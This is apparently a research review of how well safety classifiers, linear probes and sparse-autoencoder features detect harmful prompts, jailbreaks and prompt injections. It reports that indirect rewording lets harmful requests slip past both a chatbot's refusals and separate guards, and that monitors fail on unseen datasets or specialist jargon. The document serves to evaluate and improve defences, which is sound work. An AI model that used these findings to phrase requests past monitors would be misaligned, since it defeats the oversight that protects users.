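*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) suggests that separate classifiers miss the same harmful requests as a chatbot because both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Karne used indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests. Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight attempts, but only 12 of the blunt ones.

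Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer, indirect one. Answering would be reasonable if the rewording had made the request milder, so two automated graders judged the answers against the original request. For 297 of the 344 requests, both graders found at least one answer harmful.

Karne set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chatbot prompts. The last column covers the 340 indirect requests that Gemma answered, where detection would have been most useful.

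| Classifier | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Answered indirect requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 76% | 59% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 99% | 45% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 44% | 24% |

The largest guard's performance dropped the least under rewording, but size alone doesn't explain the ranking. WildGuard caught far more indirect requests than Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which are slightly larger.

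Latent Guard beats Llama Guard in Karne's test but lost to it in Mishra and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that Karne set the thresholds using ordinary, harmless conversations, while Mishra and colleagues used harmless prompts with misleading wording, which Latent Guard often flags. Karne also used different training examples and a different selection of layers for Latent Guard.

An experiment on Qwen3Guard's internal activations supports the explanation. Karne computed the average difference between the activations for blunt and indirect versions of requests, then added it to the activations while the guard processed indirect requests. This raised the share of answered requests that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%, with no change to the text. A difference computed only from harmless requests had nearly the same effect, so the guard seems to treat bluntness itself as evidence of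 harm.

Training can weaken this shortcut. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three versions of each harmful request, the model caught 98% of held-out requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%. Fine-tuning on the same data without the rewordings raised this to only 42%. The model that caught more harmful requests also wrongly flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests at several levels of explicitness to the training data reduced these false flags and left recall at 89%.

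Social-media filters have a similar weakness. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) examined AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming site Twitch, using 110 offensive texts that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had missed. The researchers replaced the names of groups in these texts with slurs and concluded that AutoMod relies on slurs to recognise hate. Hartmann and colleagues examined hate speech that commercial moderation services had missed and found that positive words such as "brave" and "respect" contributed to about 10% of the misses.

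### Ordinary paraphrase

Many rewordings are less misleading than those in the two main studies. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six safety classifiers, with one to nine billion parameters, on chatbot replies and a language model's paraphrases of them. Among replies that a classifier confidently labelled unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that it labelled safe. The verdict changed for less than 1% of the replies confidently labelled safe.

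The first range probably exaggerates the problem, because a single changed verdict among several paraphrases is enough to count. Three of the guards have rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, so few replies probably fell into this group. The same small model both wrote and checked the paraphrases, so some may have changed the meaning. Larger guards did better in two of three families.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a reply similar scores, which requires no human labels. This cut the average rate of changed verdicts by 45–81%. The improvement carried over only partly to styles absent from the training data, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. For the larger Llama Guard, the rate fell from 58% to 37% for replies it confidently rated unsafe but rose from 6% to 10% for those it confidently rated safe.

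Das and Dodge (2025) compare small and large classifiers more directly in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*. They trained 17 detectors on 10,554 real and fake news items about COVID-19, then tested them on versions that three language models had paraphrased. With the most damaging paraphraser, F1 fell from 0.921 to 0.864 for an SVM using TF-IDF and from 0.939 to 0.879 for a fine-tuned Llama model, so the SVM lost no more than Llama did. Das and Dodge call the language-model detectors more robust, and these usually had the highest scores after paraphrasing. A paraphrase has to keep many names and topic words, which may be enough for a word-based classifier when nobody has chosen the wording to mislead it.

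Detectors of harmful user comments can withstand even heavier rewriting. *Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026) tested a detector of troll comments in Korea on 1,000 comments that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had paraphrased. The detector's F1, averaged over the classes, was 0.84 before paraphrasing and between 0.81 and 0.85 after, even though the new versions shared almost no word sequences with the originals. The models had instructions to preserve each comment's stance and tone, so the hostility the detector had to recognise probably remained visible.

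## How much accuracy is lost on new datasets and topics?

A classifier can score almost perfectly in an ordinary test and still miss many harmful prompts from a source it hasn't seen. How much accuracy it loses depends on the training data and on what changes. Probes trained on a wide mix of datasets often rank prompts from a new dataset fairly well, but have more trouble separating harmful from harmless requests about the same topic.

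### Why a random split flatters a classifier

Developers usually combine several datasets, shuffle the examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with a different test portion each time. Either way, every dataset supplies both training and test examples, so a shortcut that works in training, such as detecting the slang of one forum, also works in the test and may fail only after deployment.

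A leave-one-dataset-out test removes this advantage. The developer trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats the process until every dataset has had its turn. Seventeen datasets therefore require 17 separately trained classifiers. The difference between the two kinds of test shows how much the ordinary one overstates performance:

gap = AUROC with random splits − AUROC on unseen datasets

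### A near-perfect probe meets unseen datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security vendor Zenity, ran this test on 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (commands hidden in emails, documents or other material that a chatbot processes).

Fomin merged one small dataset into a similar one, leaving 17 for the test. Six contained only malicious examples and five only harmless ones, so for these 11 a classifier could get the label right just by recognising the dataset. A linear classifier using Llama-3.1-8B's activations identified the correct dataset 89% of the time.

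Linear probes on four models all had an AUROC above 0.99 in cross-validation and a much lower one on unseen datasets.

| Monitored model | Cross-validation | Unseen datasets | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two larger models have the smaller gaps, but they also come from different families. Fomin's partial results for Llama-3.3-70B suggest that size stops helping at some point. The best probe on the 70B model averaged 83.0% accuracy on unseen datasets, compared with 82.3% for the best probe on the 8B model. That small lead is doubtful because the 70B average includes only 299 of nearly 10,000 prompts from a dataset on which the 70B probe did poorly.

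The loss in accuracy also varies widely between datasets. Mosscap is a collection of attempts to get a password out of a chatbot. The Llama-8B probe had an accuracy of 99.5% on Mosscap's own test set, but 79.4% when Fomin left Mosscap out of training. Leaving SafeGuard, another dataset, out of training lowered accuracy on it by only 1.2 points. Nor can results for one model be used to predict those for another. A probe on Llama-8B caught 99% of the attacks in a dataset called InjecAgent, while one on Qwen-2B caught none.

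Part of the gap may come from shifted scores rather than poor ranking. AUROC requires both harmful and harmless prompts, so Fomin had to pool the scores of 17 probes. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC can fall even if each ranks its own prompts well. The best threshold did vary, from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. But ranking was also poor on some datasets, with AUROC ranging from 0.994 down to 0.655 across the six that had both kinds of prompt.

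### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies. Some gave more weight to small datasets or balanced the categories of attack. Another trained the classifier so that its internal features would not reveal the dataset. None changed overall performance on unseen datasets by more than two points in either direction. (The best, which gained 0.7 points, removed unreliable features from a sparse-feature classifier.)

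The most informative failure came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. Deleting random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so it is hard to remove only the first.

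Changing what the monitored model reads helps somewhat more. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested a variant of the appended question in Anthropic's study. They added a short instruction to classify the input and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. In a leave-one-dataset-out test on 13 benchmarks, this raised AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, whose probes had little room to improve.

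Asking the model to sort inputs into classes called "A" and "B", without explaining them or mentioning harm, raised AUROC by 3.6 points for Llama and 2.7 for Gemma. Naming the real classes, "malicious" and "benign", helped mainly at a false-positive rate of 1%. David and Fomin conclude that asking the model to classify inputs matters more for ranking than the criterion it is given, though they don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

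### Sentence patterns and alarming words

Narrow training data leads to much larger losses. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on familiar data but caught 0% to 43% of the prompts in two unseen harmful datasets. The paper's text reports losses of 15 to 99 percentage points on unseen data, but its table shows 4 to 99 points overall and 56 to 99 on the harmful datasets.

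The choice of datasets may explain much of this. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and the harmful ones were mostly questions. The unseen harmful prompts were mostly instructions, so a probe that had learned to treat instructions as harmless would miss them. Monitoring a larger model did not consistently help. In the Llama and Gemma families, probes on the larger model caught fewer unseen harmful prompts than probes on the smaller one.

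To identify the shortcuts, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous part of each harmful prompt but keep its grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the sentence patterns, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes also flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process.

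Wang and colleagues also point out that a simple classifier over word sequences did nearly as well as the probes. That comparison used familiar data, where two classifiers can get similar scores for different reasons. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained both kinds of classifier on XSTest and tested them on unfamiliar data from OR-Bench, which contains both harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming.

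| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Probes on four models | 0.88–0.93 | 0.67–0.84 |

The probes lost more accuracy than the word-based classifier but stayed ahead of it, though only narrowly in one case. The probes' thresholds transferred worse than their rankings. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught 19–34% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts.

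### An embedding classifier with one source of harmless text

A classifier can score well on unseen harmful datasets by relying on a shortcut. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers on vectors from a sentence encoder with 33 million parameters. The 13,000 harmful training prompts came from one collection, and the harmful test prompts came from three others. The best classifier caught 95.9% of the harmful test prompts, losing much less accuracy than most of the probes above.

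All the harmless prompts, in both training and testing, came from a single source, so a classifier could do well by flagging everything that didn't resemble that source. The Bengali results make this explanation more plausible. The sentence encoder is an English model, yet the classifier missed so few harmful prompts in total that it must have flagged at least 87% of the 800 harmful Bengali prompts. It may have detected unfamiliar text more than harmful meaning. Testing the classifier on harmless Bengali prompts would have settled the question.

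The classifier missed all 60 examples of an attack that places a harmful request inside an innocent-looking structure. Ahmed and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for such prompts and report that it causes no false flags. But this conflicts with the precision they report, which implies about 124 false flags among 2,000 harmless prompts even at the original, higher threshold. They also write that no harmless prompt scored close to that higher threshold, which conflicts with the same precision figure.

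### Production guards by type of attack

The loss on new datasets matters less if the alternatives do worse. Fomin compared the Llama-8B probe with three classifiers that an operator can use without training them: Prompt Guard 2, which has 86 million parameters; Llama Guard 3, which has eight billion; and Llama-3.1-8B itself, prompted to act as a judge. The probe was always tested on a dataset left out of its training. The table shows the share of attacks caught, with the probe's threshold set to match each other classifier's false-positive rate.

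| Attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe | Llama Guard 3 | Probe | Prompted Llama | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 37% | 46% | 97% | 64% | 86% | 67% |
| Jailbreaks | 49% | 20% | 29% | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Indirect injections | 37% | 21% | 27% | 60% | 7% | 65% |
| Agentic attacks | – | 24% | – | 88% | 22% | 95% |
| Password extraction | 100% | 12% | 15% | 54% | 32% | 63% |
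| **Harmless prompts flagged** | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Llama Guard caught 97% of plain harmful requests, while the probe caught 64%, or 65% at the slightly looser threshold in Fomin's main comparison. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) also found that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard detected harmful requests better than a probe did.

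The probe does better than Llama Guard, however, on attacks that Llama Guard's developers did not design it to catch. It found twice as many indirect injections, which are hidden in emails, code or tables, and more than three times as many attempts to extract a password. The probe also did better than the prompted judge on agentic attacks, which are injections hidden in the output of a tool that an AI agent uses. That comparison excludes both guards because neither accepts input in the format these attacks require.

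At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, however, Prompt Guard caught more jailbreaks, indirect injections and extraction attempts than the probe. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that the probe outperforms all three rivals on indirect attacks at matched false-positive rates. Which classifier is better can therefore depend on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. Fomin also set the probe's thresholds using the harmless test prompts, so an operator who chose a threshold in advance would probably not get exactly these false-positive rates.

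Two detectors built from the same small encoder, DeBERTa-v3, show how much training can matter when size stays the same. ProtectAI's version caught no plain harmful requests and 8% of indirect injections, and it flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. Deepset's version caught more than 99% of both but flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

### One judge, four prompts

The prompted judge uses the same model as the probe, so model size can't explain its 7% detection rate on indirect injections. The instructions are a more likely cause. Fomin tested four versions on about 10,000 prompts, roughly half of them harmless, and included the probe for comparison.

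| Instructions to the judge | Indirect injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Tells the judge to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Probe, for comparison | 68.2% | 3.4% |

Some of this range comes from the usual trade-off between recall and false alarms. The "security analyst" version flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset, which would make it useless for screening email. But naming the attack in the instructions doubled recall and reduced false alarms, so better instructions can improve the judge's accuracy as well as change how readily it flags text.

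A benchmark that tries only one prompt may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model could judge. The probe had the advantage of thousands of labelled examples, while the best usable version of the judge had three. Fomin also asked the judge to reason before answering, but its replies to the attacks were cut off before they reached a verdict.

### Same topic, different intent

New datasets often cover new topics. To estimate the effect of new topics, Fomin left entire categories of attack out of training instead of single datasets. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%, probably because the two datasets in that category are similar and training on one had improved accuracy on the other. Accuracy on jailbreaks and indirect injections fell by only about one percentage point.

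Even when the topic stays the same, it can mislead a classifier. If most of the training prompts about explosives are harmful, a classifier can learn to flag the subject and block a question about mine clearance. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested for this with 70 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair had the same topic and similar phrasing, but only one asked for something harmful.

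Schwarz trained simple probes on five models and trained TF-IDF classifiers on the same data. The data came from ordinary datasets in which the harmful and harmless prompts had different sources.

| Classifier | AUROC, ordinary collections | AUROC, same-topic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.98–0.99 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Probes | 0.996–0.999 | 0.70–0.86 |

The TF-IDF classifiers did little better than chance on the pairs. The probes did better, but a threshold that caught about 95% of harmful requests in the ordinary collections also flagged 69–99% of the harmless requests in the pairs. On harmless XSTest prompts, the same thresholds flagged at most 1.2%, so a good result on one set of difficult harmless prompts did not carry over to another. (An earlier version of the paper reported AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.69, using three of the models and a different set of 163 pairs.)

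The probes scored the harmful request higher than its harmless counterpart in 83–93% of pairs, but the topic also affects the score. For example, a harmful request about explosives might score 9 and its harmless counterpart 7, while a harmful request about tax scores 6 and its counterpart 4. Each pair is in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also flags the harmless question about explosives.

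The two largest models had the highest AUROCs, 0.82 and 0.86, but their confidence intervals overlapped with those of smaller models. Training made a bigger difference than model size. When Schwarz trained classifiers on some of the pairs and tested them on others, those using TF-IDF reached 0.95 and those using activations reached at least 0.98. The TF-IDF result also means that some wording still revealed the correct label, perhaps because language models drafted the pairs.

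Schwarz also got better results without training on pairs, by fitting probes to harmful and harmless requests in 43 categories. The fitting method accounts for how activations normally vary. These probes caught 87–97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and flagged 13–26% of the harmless ones. On three other sets of pairs, they flagged fewer harmless requests but caught only 56–91% of the harmful ones. This performance may be good enough to select requests for a second check, but not to block them automatically.

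### Finance, medicine and law

In specialist fields, a classifier may fail to recognize what makes a request harmful. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts is asking for help misleading people about risk, but the request looks innocent to anyone who doesn't know the term.

In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guard model for such cases. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write prompts about them. Three other language models labelled each example, and the researchers kept it only if at least two of the three chose the same harm category. About 20,000 of the resulting 56,653 training examples concern finance, medicine or law, and the rest are general.

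On a separate test set of 2,275 examples labelled by domain experts, ExpGuard outperformed WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and up to 15.3% on replies. It also remained competitive on eight general safety benchmarks. Specialist training can therefore add knowledge that a general guard lacks without much loss on general safety tasks.

ExpGuard's training data covered all three fields, so this tests training on the right topics rather than transfer to new ones. The way the data was built may also have helped ExpGuard. GPT-4o wrote the harmful prompts from a large set of instruction templates, but Choi and colleagues used a different procedure to derive the harmless ones from Wikipedia articles. If this made harmful and harmless prompts differ in style in both the training and test sets, a guard trained on this data could tell them apart partly by style. Requests from real bankers, doctors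 and lawyers would be a stronger test.

### Social media and other languages

Hate speech researchers met these problems before chatbots were common. Fortuna and colleagues (2021) trained SVMs, a simple word-vector model and two pretrained language models on nine English datasets of abusive posts, then tested them across datasets. A classifier had to do well on familiar data to do well elsewhere, but that was not enough. Performance also depended on how many words in the new dataset were unfamiliar and on what its labels meant. Classifiers trained to detect broad categories such as "toxic" or "abusive" transferred better than those trained to detect "hate speech", which datasets define differently.

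In a broader comparison that included sentiment and reading comprehension, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) found that pretrained language models lost much less performance on unfamiliar data than models that count words. Larger pretrained models were not necessarily more robust. The probe results above are similar. Using a language model's representations helps, but using a bigger model doesn't reliably help more.

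Newer work on chatbot prompts suggests that transfer between languages can look better than it is. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained probes on English and tested them on other languages. The probes seemed to transfer well, even to languages with little training text, as long as the harmless test prompts were unrelated to the harmful ones. With harmless prompts that closely resembled the harmful ones, AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell by an average of 0.003 in English, 0.017 in other widely used languages and 0.276 in languages with little training text. A moderation team that checks a new language only against everyday conversation could miss this loss.

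## Do sparse features generalise better than dense ones?

In most direct comparisons on unfamiliar text, a well-built dense probe, which puts a weight on every number in an activation, has done at least as well as a classifier that uses only a few sparse-autoencoder features. Researchers expected the sparse classifier to do better, and it sometimes has when the language or format of the text changed.

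### From activations to a few features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list. If h is the activation and z the list of features,

z = σ(W h + b)

ĥ = V z + c

Training adjusts the matrices W and V and the constants b and c until the rebuilt activation ĥ is close to h. The function σ keeps the list sparse. In *Qwen-Scope*, a set of autoencoders that the Qwen team released in May 2026, σ keeps the 50 or 100 largest values and sets the rest to zero. Other designs add a penalty for active features to the training error.

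A sparse autoencoder is trained on ordinary text without labels. Because only a few features can be active at each token, it rebuilds activations best if each feature captures a pattern that recurs in many texts, such as a mention of poison. The autoencoder that Fomin used with Llama-3.1-8B turns 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a typical token.

Different texts activate different features, so a classifier over all 131,072 could still have far too many weights for anyone to read. Developers can reduce the number with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of every weight to the training error:

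training error + λ Σ |w_j|

The more common L2 penalty sums the squares of the weights. With λ = 1, the penalty on a weight of 0.01 is only 0.0001 under L2, so small weights stay in the model. Under L1 it is 0.01, and the penalty per unit of weight is the same however small the weight is. A feature that doesn't reduce the training error by at least λ per unit of weight therefore gets a weight of exactly zero.

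An L1 penalty can still leave a classifier with many features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), the penalty left about 1,400 of 32,768 weights nonzero. Researchers who want fewer features often choose the k features whose average activation differs most between the two classes, then fit weights for those alone.

### The argument for sparse features, and its weak points

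A sparse classifier should lose less accuracy than a dense probe on a new dataset if harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and the autoencoder has a feature for each. The sparse classifier could then use only those features, while the dense probe has thousands of weights and can also fit details of formatting and style. Danger and violence mean the same thing in a new dataset, but formatting habits change.

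One objection is that sparse features are computed from the activation, so they can't contain information that it lacks. They usually contain less, because the autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly.

Sparse features can also be shortcuts. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) found that a single feature that responds mainly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. An L1 penalty favours features that predict the training labels, even if they are unrelated to the concept the classifier is meant to detect.

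The objection about information isn't decisive, because a linear probe can use only what a weighted sum can extract. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider a model with a million possible concepts, 100 of them active at once. In theory, a nonlinear method could recover the active concepts from activations of about 920 numbers, while a linear one would need about 20,000. Many models have activations of around 4,000 numbers, so a good decomposition could reveal concepts that a linear probe would miss.

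Existing autoencoders don't seem to generalise well enough. In experiments on artificial data with known concepts, they failed on new combinations of familiar concepts, mainly because they had learned the wrong directions for the features. When given the correct directions, a slower method that works out the concepts separately for each input recovered them almost perfectly.

### Anthropic's preliminary study

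The best-known result in favour of features comes from *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), in which Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the work like early results shared at a lab meeting.

All the training prompts were synthetic. The feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the dense one, on an arguably extreme test set of prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or put into a different encoding. The gap was smaller on the original versions of the same prompts. But the dense classifier was slightly ahead on prompts written by people, which are probably closer to real traffic.

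Reading the features exposed a flaw in the training data. One feature that responded to instructions about academic formatting had a large negative weight, which pushed the verdict towards "harmless". It was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless. When the researchers added text that activated this feature to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers rated almost all of them harmless. The dense classifier had learned the same shortcut, but inspecting its largest weights had not revealed it.

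Removing the feature and retraining lowered scores on the synthetic datasets that shared the pattern, but not on the human-written prompts. The shortcut had apparently inflated the synthetic results.

Bricken and colleagues also trained decision trees, which classify inputs using a series of yes-or-no questions. A simplified example had only three questions, including whether a feature for dangerous pathogens was active. Trees were easier to read than logistic regression but less accurate. Trees built on features did better than trees built on raw activations, which is expected if single features have clearer meanings than single coordinates.

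Another experiment supports the objection about lost information. A classifier trained on the residual, the part of each activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, did about as well as one trained on the features. The researchers suggest that training the autoencoder shrinks the feature values and so leaves traces of every feature in the residual, but they didn't test this explanation.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

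In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs (sparse autoencoders) on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They chose harmful-request detection as a task on which sparse features should do well.

The classifiers' training set contained 4,046 prompts, some wrapped in jailbreaks and some in harmless instructions, such as a request to count the words in an alarming text. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and harmless instructions. A dense linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 on the new ones.

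No single feature could match this, even on the training data. Classifiers with around 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap.

The team also trained dense probes on the rebuilt activations ĥ. These probes scored lower than those trained on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on the new ones. The information the autoencoder discards may therefore matter mainly when the prompts change.

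However, the sparse features indirectly helped the dense probe. While inspecting an early version of the data, Smith and colleagues noticed a feature for question marks and realised that only the harmless training prompts included questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise the dense probe might have learned to classify prompts by these differences, as Wang and colleagues' probes seem to have done with a similar pair of datasets. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem without an autoencoder, given more time.

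### A test on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether the result depended on the task. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from identifying basketball players to judging grammar, and trained classifiers on activations from Gemma-2-9B. The sparse classifiers used 16 or 128 features.

To measure practical value, the researchers imagined a developer who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation score. Adding sparse classifiers to five standard methods changed the developer's choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. Sparse classifiers were also no better on average when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or gave some examples the wrong label.

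For eight tasks they also changed the test data, for example by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The dense probe often did better here too.

A meaningful feature may still not transfer. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so it represented something closer to the English phrase than to the concept of a room.

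Deleting features that a language model judged irrelevant improved AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. Most of the drop caused by the shift remained, so shortcuts don't seem to be the main problem. Newer autoencoders did slightly better across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant. Developers still use the 113 tasks to test new designs, including those in *Shaped SAEs* (2026).

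### Attacks from unseen datasets

In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test on Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier using sparse features had an AUROC of 0.838, against 0.912 for the dense probe. The features came from an earlier layer than the dense activations, but this can't explain much of the gap, since a dense probe at the earlier layer was slightly more accurate than the one in the main comparison.

At a threshold of 0.5, the feature classifier was more accurate than the dense probe on nine of the 17 datasets. Its average accuracy was lower because it did much worse on a few, especially a collection of 15,000 prompts, nearly all with malicious instructions hidden in emails, code or tables. Its accuracy on that collection was 26%, compared with 63% for the dense probe.

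The order reversed on Gemma-3-27B, where the feature classifier was right on 76.2% of prompts and the dense probe on 68.3%. Some of this lead may come from the choice of threshold, since the dense probe ranked prompts well and would probably have been more accurate with a different one.

Fomin fitted these classifiers with an L2 penalty, which leaves most weights nonzero. The experiment therefore compares features with activations as inputs, but doesn't test whether a classifier with only a few features would transfer better.

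Converting activations to sparse features did not remove information about which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier using the features identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 86.4% for one using dense activations from the same layer.

### Finding unstable features

To find features that depended on particular datasets, Fomin measured how much of each feature's weight remained when one dataset was missing from training. The retention of feature j is

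r_j = min over i of (w_j without dataset i / w_j with all datasets).

Suppose a feature has a weight of 4 in the full classifier, 3.6 without one dataset and 1 without another. Its retention is 1/4 = 0.25. A negative value means the feature switched from indicating harm to indicating harmlessness, or the reverse.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% on Llama and 44% on Gemma had a retention below 0.5, taken here as a sign of a shortcut. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

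A simpler check, comparing only how common each shortcut was in malicious and harmless prompts, would have missed some of them. Of the 14 shortcuts on Llama, six were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious prompts as in harmless ones, so they looked like useful evidence. One of these kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

Removing all 14 features changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Low retention may therefore indicate that a feature is unreliable, but not that it causes the errors on new data. When several features respond to similar text, leaving out a dataset can also shift weight from one to another without changing the verdicts much.

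Retention can also improve the explanation of a single verdict. A feature's contribution to the score is its activation times its weight, z_j × w_j. Fomin multiplies this by the feature's retention, r_j, so that unstable features rank lower in the explanation. This might help in cases like one unweighted explanation of an English role-play prompt about dangerous chemistry, where the third-largest contribution came from a feature labelled as non-English text or encoding.

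Weighting features by retention changed which ones ranked in the top 20 for 98% of 1,000 prompts. Features that entered the top 20 had an average retention of 0.99, compared with 0.27 for those that dropped out. But multiplying by retention would produce such a difference whether or not the new explanations were better. Fomin leaves testing the explanations with human readers to future work.

### Three more favourable results

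In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested toxicity detection in five languages. They summed each feature's activations over the tokens in a text and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. When the training and test texts were in the same language, logistic regression on these yes-or-no values reached an F1 of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.80–0.85 for a dense probe.

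Transfer between languages was weaker. Classifiers trained on English and tested on other languages scored 15–20% lower in F1 than classifiers trained on the test language. The sparse features produced the highest scores across language pairs, but their scores also varied more than the dense probe's. The best version used every available feature, so it was not a short rule.

In *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports success with a detector used commercially to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in English and Japanese messages to an AI agent. The developers could not train on real customers' details for privacy reasons, so they trained the detector on synthetic messages and tested it on real ones.

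The feature classifier found more of the personal data in real messages than any dense probe, including attention probes that the developers had tuned extensively. It used activations from Llama-3.1-8B, which ran alongside the agent only to supply them. The same Llama model scored an F1 of 51% when prompted to find the data, compared with 96% for the feature classifier.

But a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a far smaller model than Llama, matched the feature classifier when a detection had to cover exactly the right words, and beat it when covering at least half of them was enough. Goodfire argues that features are still worth having because developers can add more detectors at little extra cost. Rakuten deployed the feature classifier. The task was to find personal data, though, which has more regular forms than harmful intent.

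The simplest rule comes from *Qwen-Scope*. For each feature, the Qwen team calculated

Δ = share of toxic texts that activate it − share of clean texts that activate it

and kept up to ten features with the highest values. The detector flags a text if any of these features is active at any token, much like a keyword filter with concepts in place of words. It has no weights to fit, and each flag can be traced to a feature and a token.

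In English, the rule reached an F1 above 0.90 on a test set in which half the examples were toxic. Features chosen on English text also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Selecting features with 10% of the 4,000 labelled examples per language kept 99% of the performance.

The toxicity section gives no result for a dense probe on the same data, so it doesn't show that sparse features are better. Its headline scores also use whichever layer did best on the test set. This probably inflates them only slightly, since a layer chosen using only the selection data was usually almost as good. Gallifant and colleagues used the same multilingual collection, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

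### What could explain the disagreement

How each study combines tokens, and whether it gives the dense classifier the same tokens, accounts for part of the conflict.

| Study | Tokens used for features | Tokens used for dense classifier | Better after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Maximum over all, or last | Same | Features on translated and encoded prompts; dense on human-written ones |
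| Smith and colleagues | Maximum over all, or end of the user's turn | Same | Dense |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Last | Last | Usually dense |
| Fomin | Last of the user's message | Same | Dense on Llama, features on Gemma |
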